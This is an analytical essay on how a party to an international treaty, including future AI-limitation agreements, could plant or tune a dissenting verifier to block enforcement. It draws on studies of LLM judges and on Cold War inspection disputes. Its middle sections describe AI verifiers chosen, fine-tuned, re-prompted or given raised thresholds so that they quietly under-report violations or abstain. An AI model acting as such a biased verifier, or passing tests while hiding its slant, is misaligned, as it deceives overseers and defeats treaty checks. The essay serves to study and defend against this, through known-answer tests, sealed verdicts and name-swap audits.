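# Manufactured disagreement between verifiers as a way to stall treaty enforcement

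## How one verifier's dissent can stop enforcement

Verification is the process of checking whether the parties to an international agreement are keeping it. Inspectors visit sites, satellites photograph them, laboratories analyse samples, and then someone has to judge what the evidence shows. Enforcement comes afterwards and is usually done by others. For instance, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states do with nuclear material and refers apparent breaches to governments, chiefly by reporting to the United Nations Security Council.

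If the rules require every verifier to agree on a finding before there can be a response, a single verifier can hold up the response by disagreeing. A party that expects to be accused therefore has a reason to make sure that one disagrees.

### Terms

A *verifier* is a person, body or AI system that examines evidence and says whether a party has kept an agreement. An *AI verifier* is an AI model that does this by reading evidence of a kind the parties agreed on beforehand. A verifier's *verdict* can be violation, compliant or inconclusive. A *dissent* is a verdict that differs from those of the other verifiers, and a *manufactured dissent* is one that a party arranges to block or delay action, whatever the evidence shows.

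A *decision rule* determines whether several verdicts or votes lead to action. Under *positive consensus*, action follows only if nobody objects, so any one voter can block it, including the accused party if it has a vote. Under *negative consensus*, action follows unless everybody objects, so no single party can block it. Majority rules lie between the two. A *default rule* determines what happens if no decision comes by the deadline. If an agreement has no deadline, the default in practice is inaction, so a party that cannot win the argument can hold off enforcement by prolonging it.

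### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

These questions have recently come up for artificial intelligence as well as weapons, because governments that fear a rival's AI programme may accept limits on their own only if they can check the rival's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes a "Prover" that tries to show its compliance, perhaps falsely, and a "Verifier" that checks. It covers AI work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months. The Verifier must establish that the computing work the Prover declares took place as described, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other work, and that no hidden data centres exist.

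They propose six layers of checks for this. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer, if fully built, could cover all four tasks alone, so using several gives redundancy. But the technical layers need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get round them.

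*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches a similar view of what is feasible. It sorts possible agreements into five families. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources and, within political limits, agreements to transfer knowledge or chips. Rules on what data centres compute could become verifiable after five years of serious effort, and joint detection of AI emergencies might too. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check. The report's scheme for data centres combines special-purpose verification hardware inside them with a separate data centre, vetted by both sides, where tests can run on secret material without exposing it.

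Secrecy is also a reason to use AI verifiers, since a human inspector who reads a laboratory's training code leaves knowing what it contains. Baker and colleagues suggest that protected computing facilities could run fixed tests or allow more open-ended testing by humans or AI agents, though humans pose the greater confidentiality problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider an AI system that both sides trust and that evaluates each side's models without leaking sensitive information. They think such a system would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI.

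The RAND paper separates verification from enforcement and leaves open which organisations should do the verifying. It raises concerns about devices that can both detect and punish a violation, and one safeguard it suggests is requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects against abuse, but if approval must be unanimous, any approver can veto enforcement.

Baker and colleagues suggest five steps, in rising severity, for cases where the evidence is unclear. The Verifier could ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing consultative commission of the kind that arms-control treaties have used. It could then investigate the suspect facility or activity more intensively, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a party to request a *challenge inspection* of another party's suspected site. Next it could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally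 allows, up to reading the Prover's code. In extreme cases it could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the inquiry. Finally, the enforcing parties could impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a string of ambiguous violations does not go unpunished.

This advice is sensible for a single Verifier with unclear evidence. But it sets no time limit on any step, and it does not cover several verifiers who look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it is unclear. A party with a friendly verifier could use each step to cause more delay, at least until somebody reached the pause.

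### AI verifiers in existing agreements

As of late November 2026, no international agreement in force appears to use an AI verifier. The closest thing is a proposal President Trump made to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, when he said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the convention's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that the passage lasted under two minutes and found little substance in it. The convention still had no standing verification regime in August 2026 (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

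The United States and China have gone less far, and their agreements leave any verifier very little to check. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither comes with any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In mid-November the emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month the two presidents reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions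 made with AI, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Nobody has yet observed a government exploiting an AI verifier in a treaty dispute, so the evidence on how it might happen comes from tests of AI models and from older agreements with human verifiers.

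### Four ways to obtain a dissent

The most direct way for a party to secure a dissent is to choose or build the verifier. A party entitled to name a panel member can name someone whose answer it can predict, and a party that supplies an AI model can supply one it trained itself. After that, the party need not do anything irregular, and the verifier's dissent may be sincere. The same worry applies to equipment, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into chips.

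A party can also tune a verifier that everyone has already accepted. For an AI model, this might mean further training, different instructions, or a higher threshold for reporting a violation. For a human organization, it might mean changes to the staff, budget or terms of reference. A small shift may be enough, because the party needs a different answer only in doubtful cases. This makes tuning harder to catch than outright control. A *known-answer test*, which gives a verifier cases whose true answer only the examiner knows, would quickly expose a model that always answers "compliant", because an honest verifier that catches 95% of violations would miss two in a row only once in 400 trials. A model with a slightly raised threshold could pass the same test if the test cases were clearer than the real ones.

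A party can argue for a faulty verifier without having access to it. If one verifier already errs in the party's favour, the party can defend its method, oppose its replacement and insist that its verdict count equally with the rest. It can also supply an innocent explanation to support a favourable verdict. Such arguments often start from something true. Daley recalls the long argument over a ban on nuclear tests, in which critics pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban could choose the most permissive assumptions and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject it. They wanted to prevent a treaty, but a party accused of breaking one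 could exploit uncertainty in the same way. For example, it could insist that a suspicious tremor was an earthquake, since seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell earthquakes from explosions.

The remaining method is to withhold a verifier so that the rest lack a quorum, the smallest number of verifiers that can give a valid finding. The party declines to appoint its member, refuses a visa, or lets a term expire without a successor. Whether this works depends on the decision rule. Under positive consensus with no quorum requirement, the others can proceed because an absent verifier raises no objection. If the rule requires three verdicts of "violation", an absence blocks action just as a dissenting vote would. Baker and colleagues mention a countermeasure from nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation.

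A party must do any building or tuning before the case arises, or at least before anyone reads the evidence, but it can start arguing or withholding on the day of the accusation.

### Sincere and manufactured dissent

Honest verifiers disagree too, because whistleblowers and intelligence agencies often produce evidence that is only suggestive, and technical tests turn up anomalies with legitimate explanations. Whether a dissent is manufactured depends on how it came about, not on whether it is correct. A party that has kept the agreement but fears a false accusation might plant a friendly verifier, whose verdict of "compliant" would be true. A sincere dissenter may also be wrong.

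The verdict itself therefore reveals little, and measures to protect secrets can make it reveal even less. Baker and colleagues would have compliance tests reveal as little as a yes or a no, so that nothing else leaks. They accept that a fuller output would be clearer but would expose more. With only yes-or-no answers, an outsider who sees two answers of "no" and one of "yes" cannot examine the reasoning, and must judge the dissent by the dissenting verifier's origin and past record.

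The accused party's allies may also want a dissent, since they may prefer a blocked case to an open quarrel. Those who would have to enforce the agreement may be reluctant too. The RAND paper lists possible responses ranging from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attack, and notes that these harm both sides and would ideally deter violations without being used. A government facing such harm can be relieved by a verdict of "inconclusive", and it can help stall enforcement without arranging the dissent, simply by not asking where it came from.

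### The arithmetic of three verifiers

The damage one planted verifier can do depends almost entirely on the decision rule. Suppose, for illustration, that three verifiers examine the same case and that their errors are independent. Each catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 2% of cases where the party has complied.

If three honest verifiers each have an independent 95% chance of detecting a violation, a rule that requires all three to say "violation" catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, of violations. A rule that requires only two also catches the cases in which exactly one verifier misses, which are 3 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 13.5%, for a total of 99.3%. If one of the three instead always says "compliant", the unanimity rule never leads to action, and the two-of-three rule does so only when both honest verifiers detect the violation, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95, or about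 90%, of cases.

| Verdicts of "violation" needed for action | Three honest: violations caught | Three honest: false alarms | One planted: violations caught | One planted: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 85.7% | 0.0008% | 0% | 0% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.12% | 90.3% | 0.04% |
| Any one | 99.99% | 5.9% | 99.8% | 4.0% |

Even with three honest verifiers, a unanimity rule misses one violation in seven. If a second examination brings fresh and independent errors, the chance of catching the violation in at least one round rises to 98%. Repeating the examination doesn't help against a planted verifier, who gives the same answer every time. Adding sources of evidence doesn't help either if all of them must agree. Six independent sources that each caught 95% of violations would all detect the same violation only 73.5% of the time.

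A split vote is also evidence that a verifier was planted. When a violation has occurred, three honest verifiers split two to one in 13.5% of cases, while a panel with one planted member does so in 90.3%, nearly seven times as often. An observer who initially saw a 10% chance that one member was planted should raise that to about 43% after a split, enough to justify an inquiry into the dissenter but well short of proof.

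The argument for requiring unanimity is that it produces the fewest false alarms. If three honest verifiers examine 20 compliant data centres every month, a rule that lets any one of them trigger action would produce about 14 wrongful findings a year. A two-of-three rule would produce one every three or four years, and unanimity about one every 500 years. The any-one rule is also open to abuse, because an accuser could plant a verifier that always reports a violation and so have every data centre found in violation. Under the two-of-three rule, the same verifier would raise the false alarm rate from 0.12% to about 4%, a substantial but limited increase.

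The two-of-three rule looks like the best of these against a single plant, whichever side arranged it, but it fails completely against two. It also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, which would be doubtful if all three were AI models with similar training. Three copies of one model would miss the same violations, so together they would catch 95%, the same as a single copy, and whoever had tampered with the original would control all three verdicts.

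### What a delay is worth

A violator may only need to delay enforcement until it has finished what the treaty forbids. For example, a treaty might forbid a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, of 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used this figure as a threshold for reporting to the government. If a cluster had 100,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieved 40% of that peak, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The run would finish about a day before the end of the 30-day period after which UN sanctions against Iran were to return.

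The time required depends on the assumed speed and number of chips. In an estimate of storage costs, Baker and colleagues assume an H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, which would cut the time to under 15 days. At the slower rate, a million chips would need less than three days, and 5,000 chips would need more than a year and a half. A month's delay therefore greatly helps a party that already has a very large cluster, but does little for one that does not. Baker and colleagues estimate that frontier AI development used close to hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

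Delay matters more here than in disputes where a late remedy can still undo some of the damage, because once a model exists, its owner can copy it. Daley says that a regime which detects a forbidden run only after training and copying provides information but no warning. He calls for monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and consequences that the parties have agreed on in advance.

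The precautionary pause on RAND's list would remove the advantage of delay, since a party gains nothing from prolonging the argument while its cluster is switched off. But it would shift the cost of delay to the accused party, which may be innocent. At the H100 rental price of $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 29 days would forfeit about $139 million of computing, not counting the time lost in a race with competitors.

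## AI verifiers chosen or tuned for the verdict they will give

If a treaty lets each party supply one AI verifier, the verifier would probably be a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. It would take in evidence such as power readings, chip logs or training code, together with the treaty's rules and a set of instructions, and return a verdict with reasons. The party that supplies it chooses the model, decides how much evidence it needs before it reports a violation, and writes the definitions, instructions and training examples that specify what counts as a violation. Honest parties have to make these choices too, so it is hard to recognise when a party has used them to arrange a dissent.

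The closest experiments to choosing or tuning a verifier for its verdict use language models as "judges" that grade texts, or the conduct of other AI systems, against written rules. How much those judges' verdicts vary gives a rough idea of how far an owner could shift a verifier's verdict.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The problem is older than language models. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied simple statistical models that predict whether the police will arrest a defendant again, and measured in two ways how much models of about the same accuracy could disagree. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if one replaced the most accurate model with a single competitor of nearly the same accuracy. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one such competitor gives the opposite prediction.

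The smallest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25, and no model of the permitted kind can get more than three groups right. Four models get three groups right, and each fails on a different group. All four therefore score 75%, any two disagree on 50 cases, and on every case one disagrees with the other three.

Results on real data were less extreme. On the news organisation ProPublica's records of 5,380 defendants, the most accurate model was wrong about a third of the time. A competing model one percentage point less accurate gave the opposite prediction for 17% of the defendants, and 44% would have received a different prediction from at least one model within that margin. This second measure, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets.

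Marx and colleagues found these competing models by computing, for each defendant, the most accurate model that reversed that defendant's prediction. For one defendant, this model had the same error rates as the best one, 32.7% on the data used to fit it and 33.4% on fresh data. A dishonest owner could run the same search for a model that reverses the verdict on its own conduct. Comparing models fitted by a standard method would understate the danger. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models that way and counted the disagreements, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%.

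Two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If one verifier errs in 5% of test cases and a rival errs in at most 6%, they can disagree on at most 11%. This limit applies only to the test cases, which will not include the conduct in dispute.

The same problem occurs in medicine, where some patients' diagnoses depended only on the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off a model's training, according to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). An owner who picks a verifier because its verdicts suit them can plausibly say they picked it for robustness, since *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that people choosing among similarly accurate models can take fairness or robustness into account without giving up accuracy.

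### Choosing a language model

In *BMMS* (2026), three judge models checked the same 40 answers by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for breaches of its rules. The main judge, from Anthropic, found breaches in 14 answers (35%), Google's in 9 (22.5%) and OpenAI's in 17 (42.5%). The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, but OpenAI's judge was the harshest on OpenAI's own model. A model's owner therefore could not assume that its own verifier would be lenient, and would have to try several to find one that was.

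Larger comparisons also show judges disagreeing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked judges to use a written safety policy and records of AI agents' actions to decide whether each agent had behaved safely. Pairs of their four main judges agreed on 63% to 88% of the records. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one judge graded 300 conversations twice, with a change to its instructions in between, and gave the same verdict 92% of the time. Pairs of different judges agreed 77% to 90% of the time.

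A ranking does not settle which judge is best. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on four datasets, and three different models took the top places. An owner allowed to propose the shared test can therefore choose one on which its favoured model does well.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several differently worded instructions per task, to see whether any combination of model and instructions would lead a researcher to a wrong statistical conclusion. Some combination hid the effect in 98.1% of cases where one existed, and produced a false one in 94.4% of cases where none did. These conclusions were about averages over many texts, and a verdict on a single data centre may be harder or easier to reverse. Two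 other findings apply more directly to verification. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, where the evidence lay close to the line between one conclusion and the other, and an outsider could hardly ever tell afterwards that someone had picked the combination for its result. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to subvert verification, and trying a few hundred combinations would cost a tiny fraction of that.

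A dissent from a hand-picked verifier could be as well argued as the verdict it opposes, so reading its reasons may not reveal that the verifier was chosen for its verdict. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models repeatedly on 500 legal questions, and the models contradicted themselves on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of them. A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how they weighed the arguments.

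National bias can also affect a verifier's verdict. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, collected 19,712 responses on questions that divide the United States and China. The developer's country, the language of the question and the subject each shifted the answers by about the same amount, and every model, including the American ones, leaned further towards China when questioned in Mandarin. If a treaty's evidence exists in both English and Mandarin, the verdict can therefore depend on which version the verifier reads. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked four models which of two countries' accounts of a historical event was correct and also found clear bias. One variation told the model to answer as a Chinese patriot. Anyone allowed to read a verifier's instructions would notice that line, but a preference that comes from the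 model's original training wouldn't appear there.

### Raising the threshold

An AI verifier in effect scores how strongly the evidence points to a violation, and reports a violation only if the score passes a threshold. Suppose that compliant cases score 0 on average, doubtful violations 2.5 and clear violations 5, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An honest owner sets the threshold at 2, and a dishonest one raises it to 3.

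| Threshold | Clear violations reported | Doubtful violations reported | False alarms | Accuracy on a test that is half clear violations, half compliant cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 69.1% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 0.1% | 98.8% |

Both settings get the same score on the shared test. The owner can defend the higher setting as the careful choice because it raises fewer false alarms, but it also misses more than two-thirds of doubtful violations.

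A verifier can also answer "inconclusive" whenever it is unsure. If action requires three verdicts of "violation", this answer blocks it as surely as "compliant" would and is easier to defend. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an honest way to set this up. The judge estimates its uncertainty about each case and gives a verdict only if the estimate falls below a limit. The researchers set that limit using cases labelled by humans, so that the error rate among the verdicts stays below a chosen level. But the guarantee covers only the cases the judge decides. A judge that decided one case in ten could satisfy it easily, so an owner could show a formal guarantee of accuracy for a verifier that almost never reports anything.

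Tuning a verifier to abstain more often is hard to criticise because there are good reasons to abstain. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Luna answered legal questions, some of which had no correct option. On those it still chose an option 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Making the model abstain below a high confidence threshold removed many of the wrong choices, but *Commit or Abstain?* notes that such a threshold has to be found on labelled data. Whoever supplies the labelled cases can therefore influence how often the verifier abstains.

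The software around the model can also contain hidden defaults. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, judges chose between answers A and B, and if the program could not read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for A. In Weng and colleagues' study, one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, often returned replies the program could not read. Rewording the policy changed either 7.6% or 26.6% of its verdicts, depending on how they counted those replies. Even a rule that counts unreadable replies as "inconclusive" would benefit an owner whose verifier often produces them.

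### Definitions, instructions and training examples

Weng and colleagues also tested how rewording a judge's policy changes its verdicts. They wrote a strict and a lenient version covering the same risks, with "any violation" in the strict one becoming "clear and significant violations" in the lenient one, and ran both on 200 records. Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed 32% of verdicts for the steadiest judge and 70.5% for the least steady. Across five judges, 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. Treaties contain many phrases such as "significant" and "militarily relevant", and an owner who writes its verifier's instructions can choose how to interpret them.

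Even rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed some of the judge's verdicts. Three people checked that each rewritten policy matched the original in force, scope, exceptions and three other respects. Moving the exceptions from their clauses to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which the judge contradicted itself on identical input. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes changed 2.5% to 10.5%, mostly towards "unsafe".

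Better models may solve part of this problem by being less sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge that Weng and colleagues tried, showed no extra verdict changes under equivalent wording. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports a similar result for legal interpretation: GPT-5 with its reasoning mode was fairly robust to how the question was worded, though its answers matched human readings poorly. But GPT-5.6 Sol changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient. A judge should respond to such a change, but this means that whoever writes the instructions has more control over the verdicts of a capable verifier than over those of one that reads the instructions erratically.

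Training examples are harder to inspect than instructions. Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, can greatly change a judge's accuracy. The judges in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) had to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. Before fine-tuning, a small model found it in 5.5% of cases and a larger one in 51.4%. Afterwards, each found it in at least 310 of 311 new cases. When the researchers altered the records, one copy of the larger model lost 41 correct answers and another lost 4, although the two differed only in their random seed and both had scored almost perfectly before.

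Fine-tuning can also change which answer a model tends to give when a case is unclear. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) found that families of models favour different labels when they classify Chinese policy texts, and that training one model, Qwen3-14B, on experts' labels sharply reduced its slant. An owner who chose the training examples could presumably use the same method to add a slant. If every doubtful case in the training set were labelled "compliant", the verifier would learn to label such cases compliant, and each training label might be defensible on its own. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), in which two models made opposite kinds of error on the same hate-speech task, recommends treating the model and its instructions together as the measuring instrument. For a treaty, the instrument would also have to include the training examples, the threshold and the rule for unreadable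 replies.

### Known-answer tests

A party that must accept another's verifier can first require the verifier to pass a known-answer test, much as weapons inspectors send control samples to the chemical laboratories they rely on. Suppose the test contains 50 known violations and the verifier must report at least 39. If it detects each one independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing is the sum of C(50, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*) for *k* from 39 to 50, where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 50.

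| Share of violations the verifier detects | Average number found | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 45 | 99.7% |
| 80% | 40 | 71.1% |
| 70% | 35 | 13.9% |
| 60% (planted) | 30 | 0.6% |

In a test of 50 cases, the honest verifier fails only if it misses 12 or more, which happens about once in 310 tests. The planted verifier passes about once in 176 tests, so a single test separates the two very well.

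An owner who knows the pass mark would tune the verifier to detect more than 60% of violations. One tuned to detect 80% passes seven times in ten, but would still miss twice as many violations in real cases as the honest verifier. A larger test separates the two more reliably. With 200 cases and a pass mark of 170, the honest verifier would fail about 1% of the time and the 80% verifier would pass about 4% of the time.

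Adding more test cases in the same mixture does little to stop an owner who wants the verifier to miss one particular type of violation. Suppose two of the 50 cases involve splitting a forbidden training run among several declared data centres. The planted verifier never reports this type but detects 90% of all others. To pass, it must find at least 39 of the other 48 violations, which it does 98.1% of the time. If it can find all 48, it scores higher than the honest verifier's average.

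Examiners can look at the results type by type and reject any verifier that misses every case of one type. An honest verifier misses both cases of a given type only 1% of the time, but if the 50 cases cover 25 types with two cases each, this rule would reject 22% of honest verifiers. With three cases of each type, 75 in all, the figure falls to 2.5%, and the rule still rejects any verifier that misses all violations of one type. It would usually pass a verifier that caught half the violations of one type, since such a verifier misses all three cases only one time in eight. The rule also doesn't cover types of violation that the examiners have not thought of. More generally, planted behaviour can escape testing, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that benchmark results alone cannot guarantee a judge's integrity.

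The test also needs compliant cases. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged whether AI agents had broken certain policies, and two of the researchers labelled the same cases. The humans found violations in 42 of 207 cases. The model caught 38 of these, or 90%, which would be enough to pass a test made up only of violations. But it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases that the humans considered compliant. A party that wanted to harass a rival would have reason to choose such a verifier.

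Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026), in *TenetBench*, show how to build better cases. They tested whether AI assistants would help professionals break their own codes of ethics, and paired each of 3,433 improper requests with a legitimate one on the same scenario. A judge that reacts to the general look of a case will get one of each pair wrong. They also checked whether their judge was applying the rule it was given. In 300 answers that the judge had found in violation, they replaced the relevant clause with one from another profession's code, and the verdict changed to "not violated" in 91% of cases. When the new clause came from the same code, the verdict changed in 69%, partly because some of those clauses did apply to the answer. Examiners could test a treaty verifier the same way by giving it a rule unrelated to the evidence, or one the owner has plainly broken. If it still reports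 a violation in the first case, or still finds the owner compliant in the second, it is not applying the rule.

The test must include doubtful cases, because a raised threshold shows up only there, but people often disagree about the right answers. Anichkov and colleagues' three specialists were unanimous in only 75% of cases about whether a clause was violated. Examiners can avoid this problem by staging violations at their own site and handing over only part of the evidence, so they know the truth however thin the evidence looks. This costs more than writing cases at a desk, and the owner may object that a staged violation does not resemble a real one.

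### Frozen versions

Testing a verifier is of little use if its owner can change it afterwards. Anichkov and colleagues fixed their judge's model, instructions and list of inputs before any human had labelled the comparison cases, so that nobody could tune the judge to match the labels. A treaty could similarly require each party to deposit its complete verifier, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change, and to repeat the admission test after every update. A neutral body could then rerun a deposited verifier on the same evidence, just as replaying a computation can settle certain disputes over software.

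The date of the freeze matters because an owner that chooses its verifier after planning a violation can test candidates on mock-ups of that violation and deposit the one that clears it. Even after an early freeze, the owner can study its own verifier for weaknesses and plan a violation that exploits them. Freezing also preserves honest mistakes, and Anichkov and colleagues accept that an error in a frozen judge lasts until the end of the exercise. That might be tolerable in a study lasting weeks, but hardly in a treaty lasting decades. The parties will therefore need updates, and each update gives owners another chance to tune their verifiers.

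A frozen model can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran one fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons, with identical inputs and the setting that should make its replies least variable. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of them. On the other ten, two runs disagreed about 32% of the time, as expected if the model gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. At those odds, an owner who could privately rerun a case up to five times would get the less likely answer at least once 67% of the time, and could submit it. If the rules instead require five recorded runs and take the majority verdict, the more likely answer wins 94% of the time.

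### Sealed verdicts

If an owner sees the other verdicts before submitting its own, it can tell whether it needs a dissent and prepare one that answers the others' reasoning. To prevent this, each party can file a cryptographic fingerprint of its verifier's verdict and reasons, and all of them can then reveal the originals together. A verdict changed after filing would no longer match its fingerprint.

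Sealing verdicts also keeps honest verifiers from swaying one another. Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges argue for up to three rounds. When a weak judge, which was right about 46% of the time alone, debated a much stronger one, the accuracy of the final decision rose by 29 to 32 percentage points over the first round. That gain is a reason to allow discussion, but two verifiers that agree afterwards may not be giving independent opinions, and a capable planted verifier might pull a weaker honest one toward the wrong verdict. Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of the shift came from argument and how much from their program's handling of unreadable replies, because they had not kept the raw replies. The parties could seal the verdicts first, hold the discussion afterwards and keep complete records of both.

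Sealing cannot make similar verifiers independent. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes by one model shared nearly all their errors, so using five votes instead of one raised a weak judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would have, so even three different AI verifiers would probably fall short of the detection rate calculated for the two-of-three rule.

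### Records of whose side the errors favour

Human tribunals provide a precedent for counting how often arbitrators side with the party that appointed them. In investment arbitration, companies bring claims against states before three arbitrators, and each side usually appoints one. In 2009 Albert Jan van den Berg surveyed some 150 published decisions and found that nearly all the dissents favoured the party that had appointed the dissenter. *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015) is his reply to Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg, who had called it wrongheaded to presume such arbitrators untrustworthy. The pattern has innocent explanations. Parties appoint people whose known views already suit them, and the winner's appointee has little reason to dissent. Such a count therefore cannot show whether an arbitrator was loyal to the appointing party or was chosen for views they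 already held, though either kind of arbitrator could block a treaty's enforcement.

AI verifiers are easier to test cleanly for partiality than human ones. An examiner can give a model the same evidence twice with the parties' names exchanged, and it will not remember the first time. Guey and colleagues similarly gave their models each statement and its reverse, so that a model's habit of agreeing with whatever it reads would cancel out and leave its actual leaning. Suppose an examiner runs 200 name-swapped pairs, the verdict differs in 12, and in 11 of those it is milder when the verifier's owner is the accused. An impartial verifier would produce a split at least that favourable to the owner about 0.3% of the time. Repeating the test over the life of a treaty could reveal a partiality too slight for any admission test to catch, as long as the owner cannot tell the test cases from real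 ones.

Exchanging the parties' names will not reveal a verifier that is equally lenient to all of them. That leniency still helps whichever party intends to cheat, so the record also has to show how many known violations the verifier missed, whoever committed them.

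## Inspection bodies seated by rival blocs, 1950 to 1961

A treaty that lets rival parties each appoint a verifier has to settle what happens if one of them appoints nobody or the verifiers split evenly. Between 1950 and 1961 the Soviet and Western blocs fought over three bodies whose founders had settled these points badly or could not agree on them: the commissions for disputes under peace treaties in eastern Europe, the body supervising the armistice in Korea, and the inspectorate that the nuclear powers were planning for a ban on nuclear tests. In all three, whether anyone could make a finding depended more on the rules for filling seats than on the evidence.

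### Empty seats in eastern Europe

Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had fought on Germany's side, and their 1947 peace treaties required them to respect human rights. In 1949 the United States, Britain and other signatories accused them of failing to do so. The treaties sent such disputes first to the American, British and Soviet heads of mission in the capital concerned. If these diplomats did not resolve a dispute within two months, either party could demand a three-member commission. Each party appointed one member, and the two parties together chose the third from another country. If they could not agree on the third member within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose. The commission's majority decision was binding.

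A planted member could not have blocked such a commission, because the complainant's representative and the neutral member could outvote the accused state's representative. Appointing nobody was a surer way to prevent a decision, and all three governments did so. They rejected the charges, denied that any dispute existed and said they had no legal duty to appoint a representative.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (First Phase)* (1950), the Court held by eleven votes to three that disputes existed and that the three states had to appoint members to the commissions that would hear them. The Assembly had allowed them thirty days to comply, and none did. The Court then had to decide whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway, so that this member and the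 complainant's representative could hear the case. In the *Second Phase* opinion (1950), it held by eleven votes to two that he could not.

The majority read the clause as a sequence in which each party appoints its own member, the parties try to agree on a third, and the Secretary-General appoints one only if they fail. His power came solely from the parties' agreement, so the judges construed it strictly. The treaties covered a failure to agree on a third member, but not the much more serious case of a party refusing to take part at all. The three states were responsible for this breach, but it could not enlarge the Secretary-General's powers, since the Court's duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

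The judges also objected that two members could decide only unanimously, so the representative of the one party present could block any decision. This argument is weak because that party would have been the complainant, with no reason to block its own case. Their stronger objection was that a two-member commission would have less moral authority, because the accuser would have chosen one of the two.

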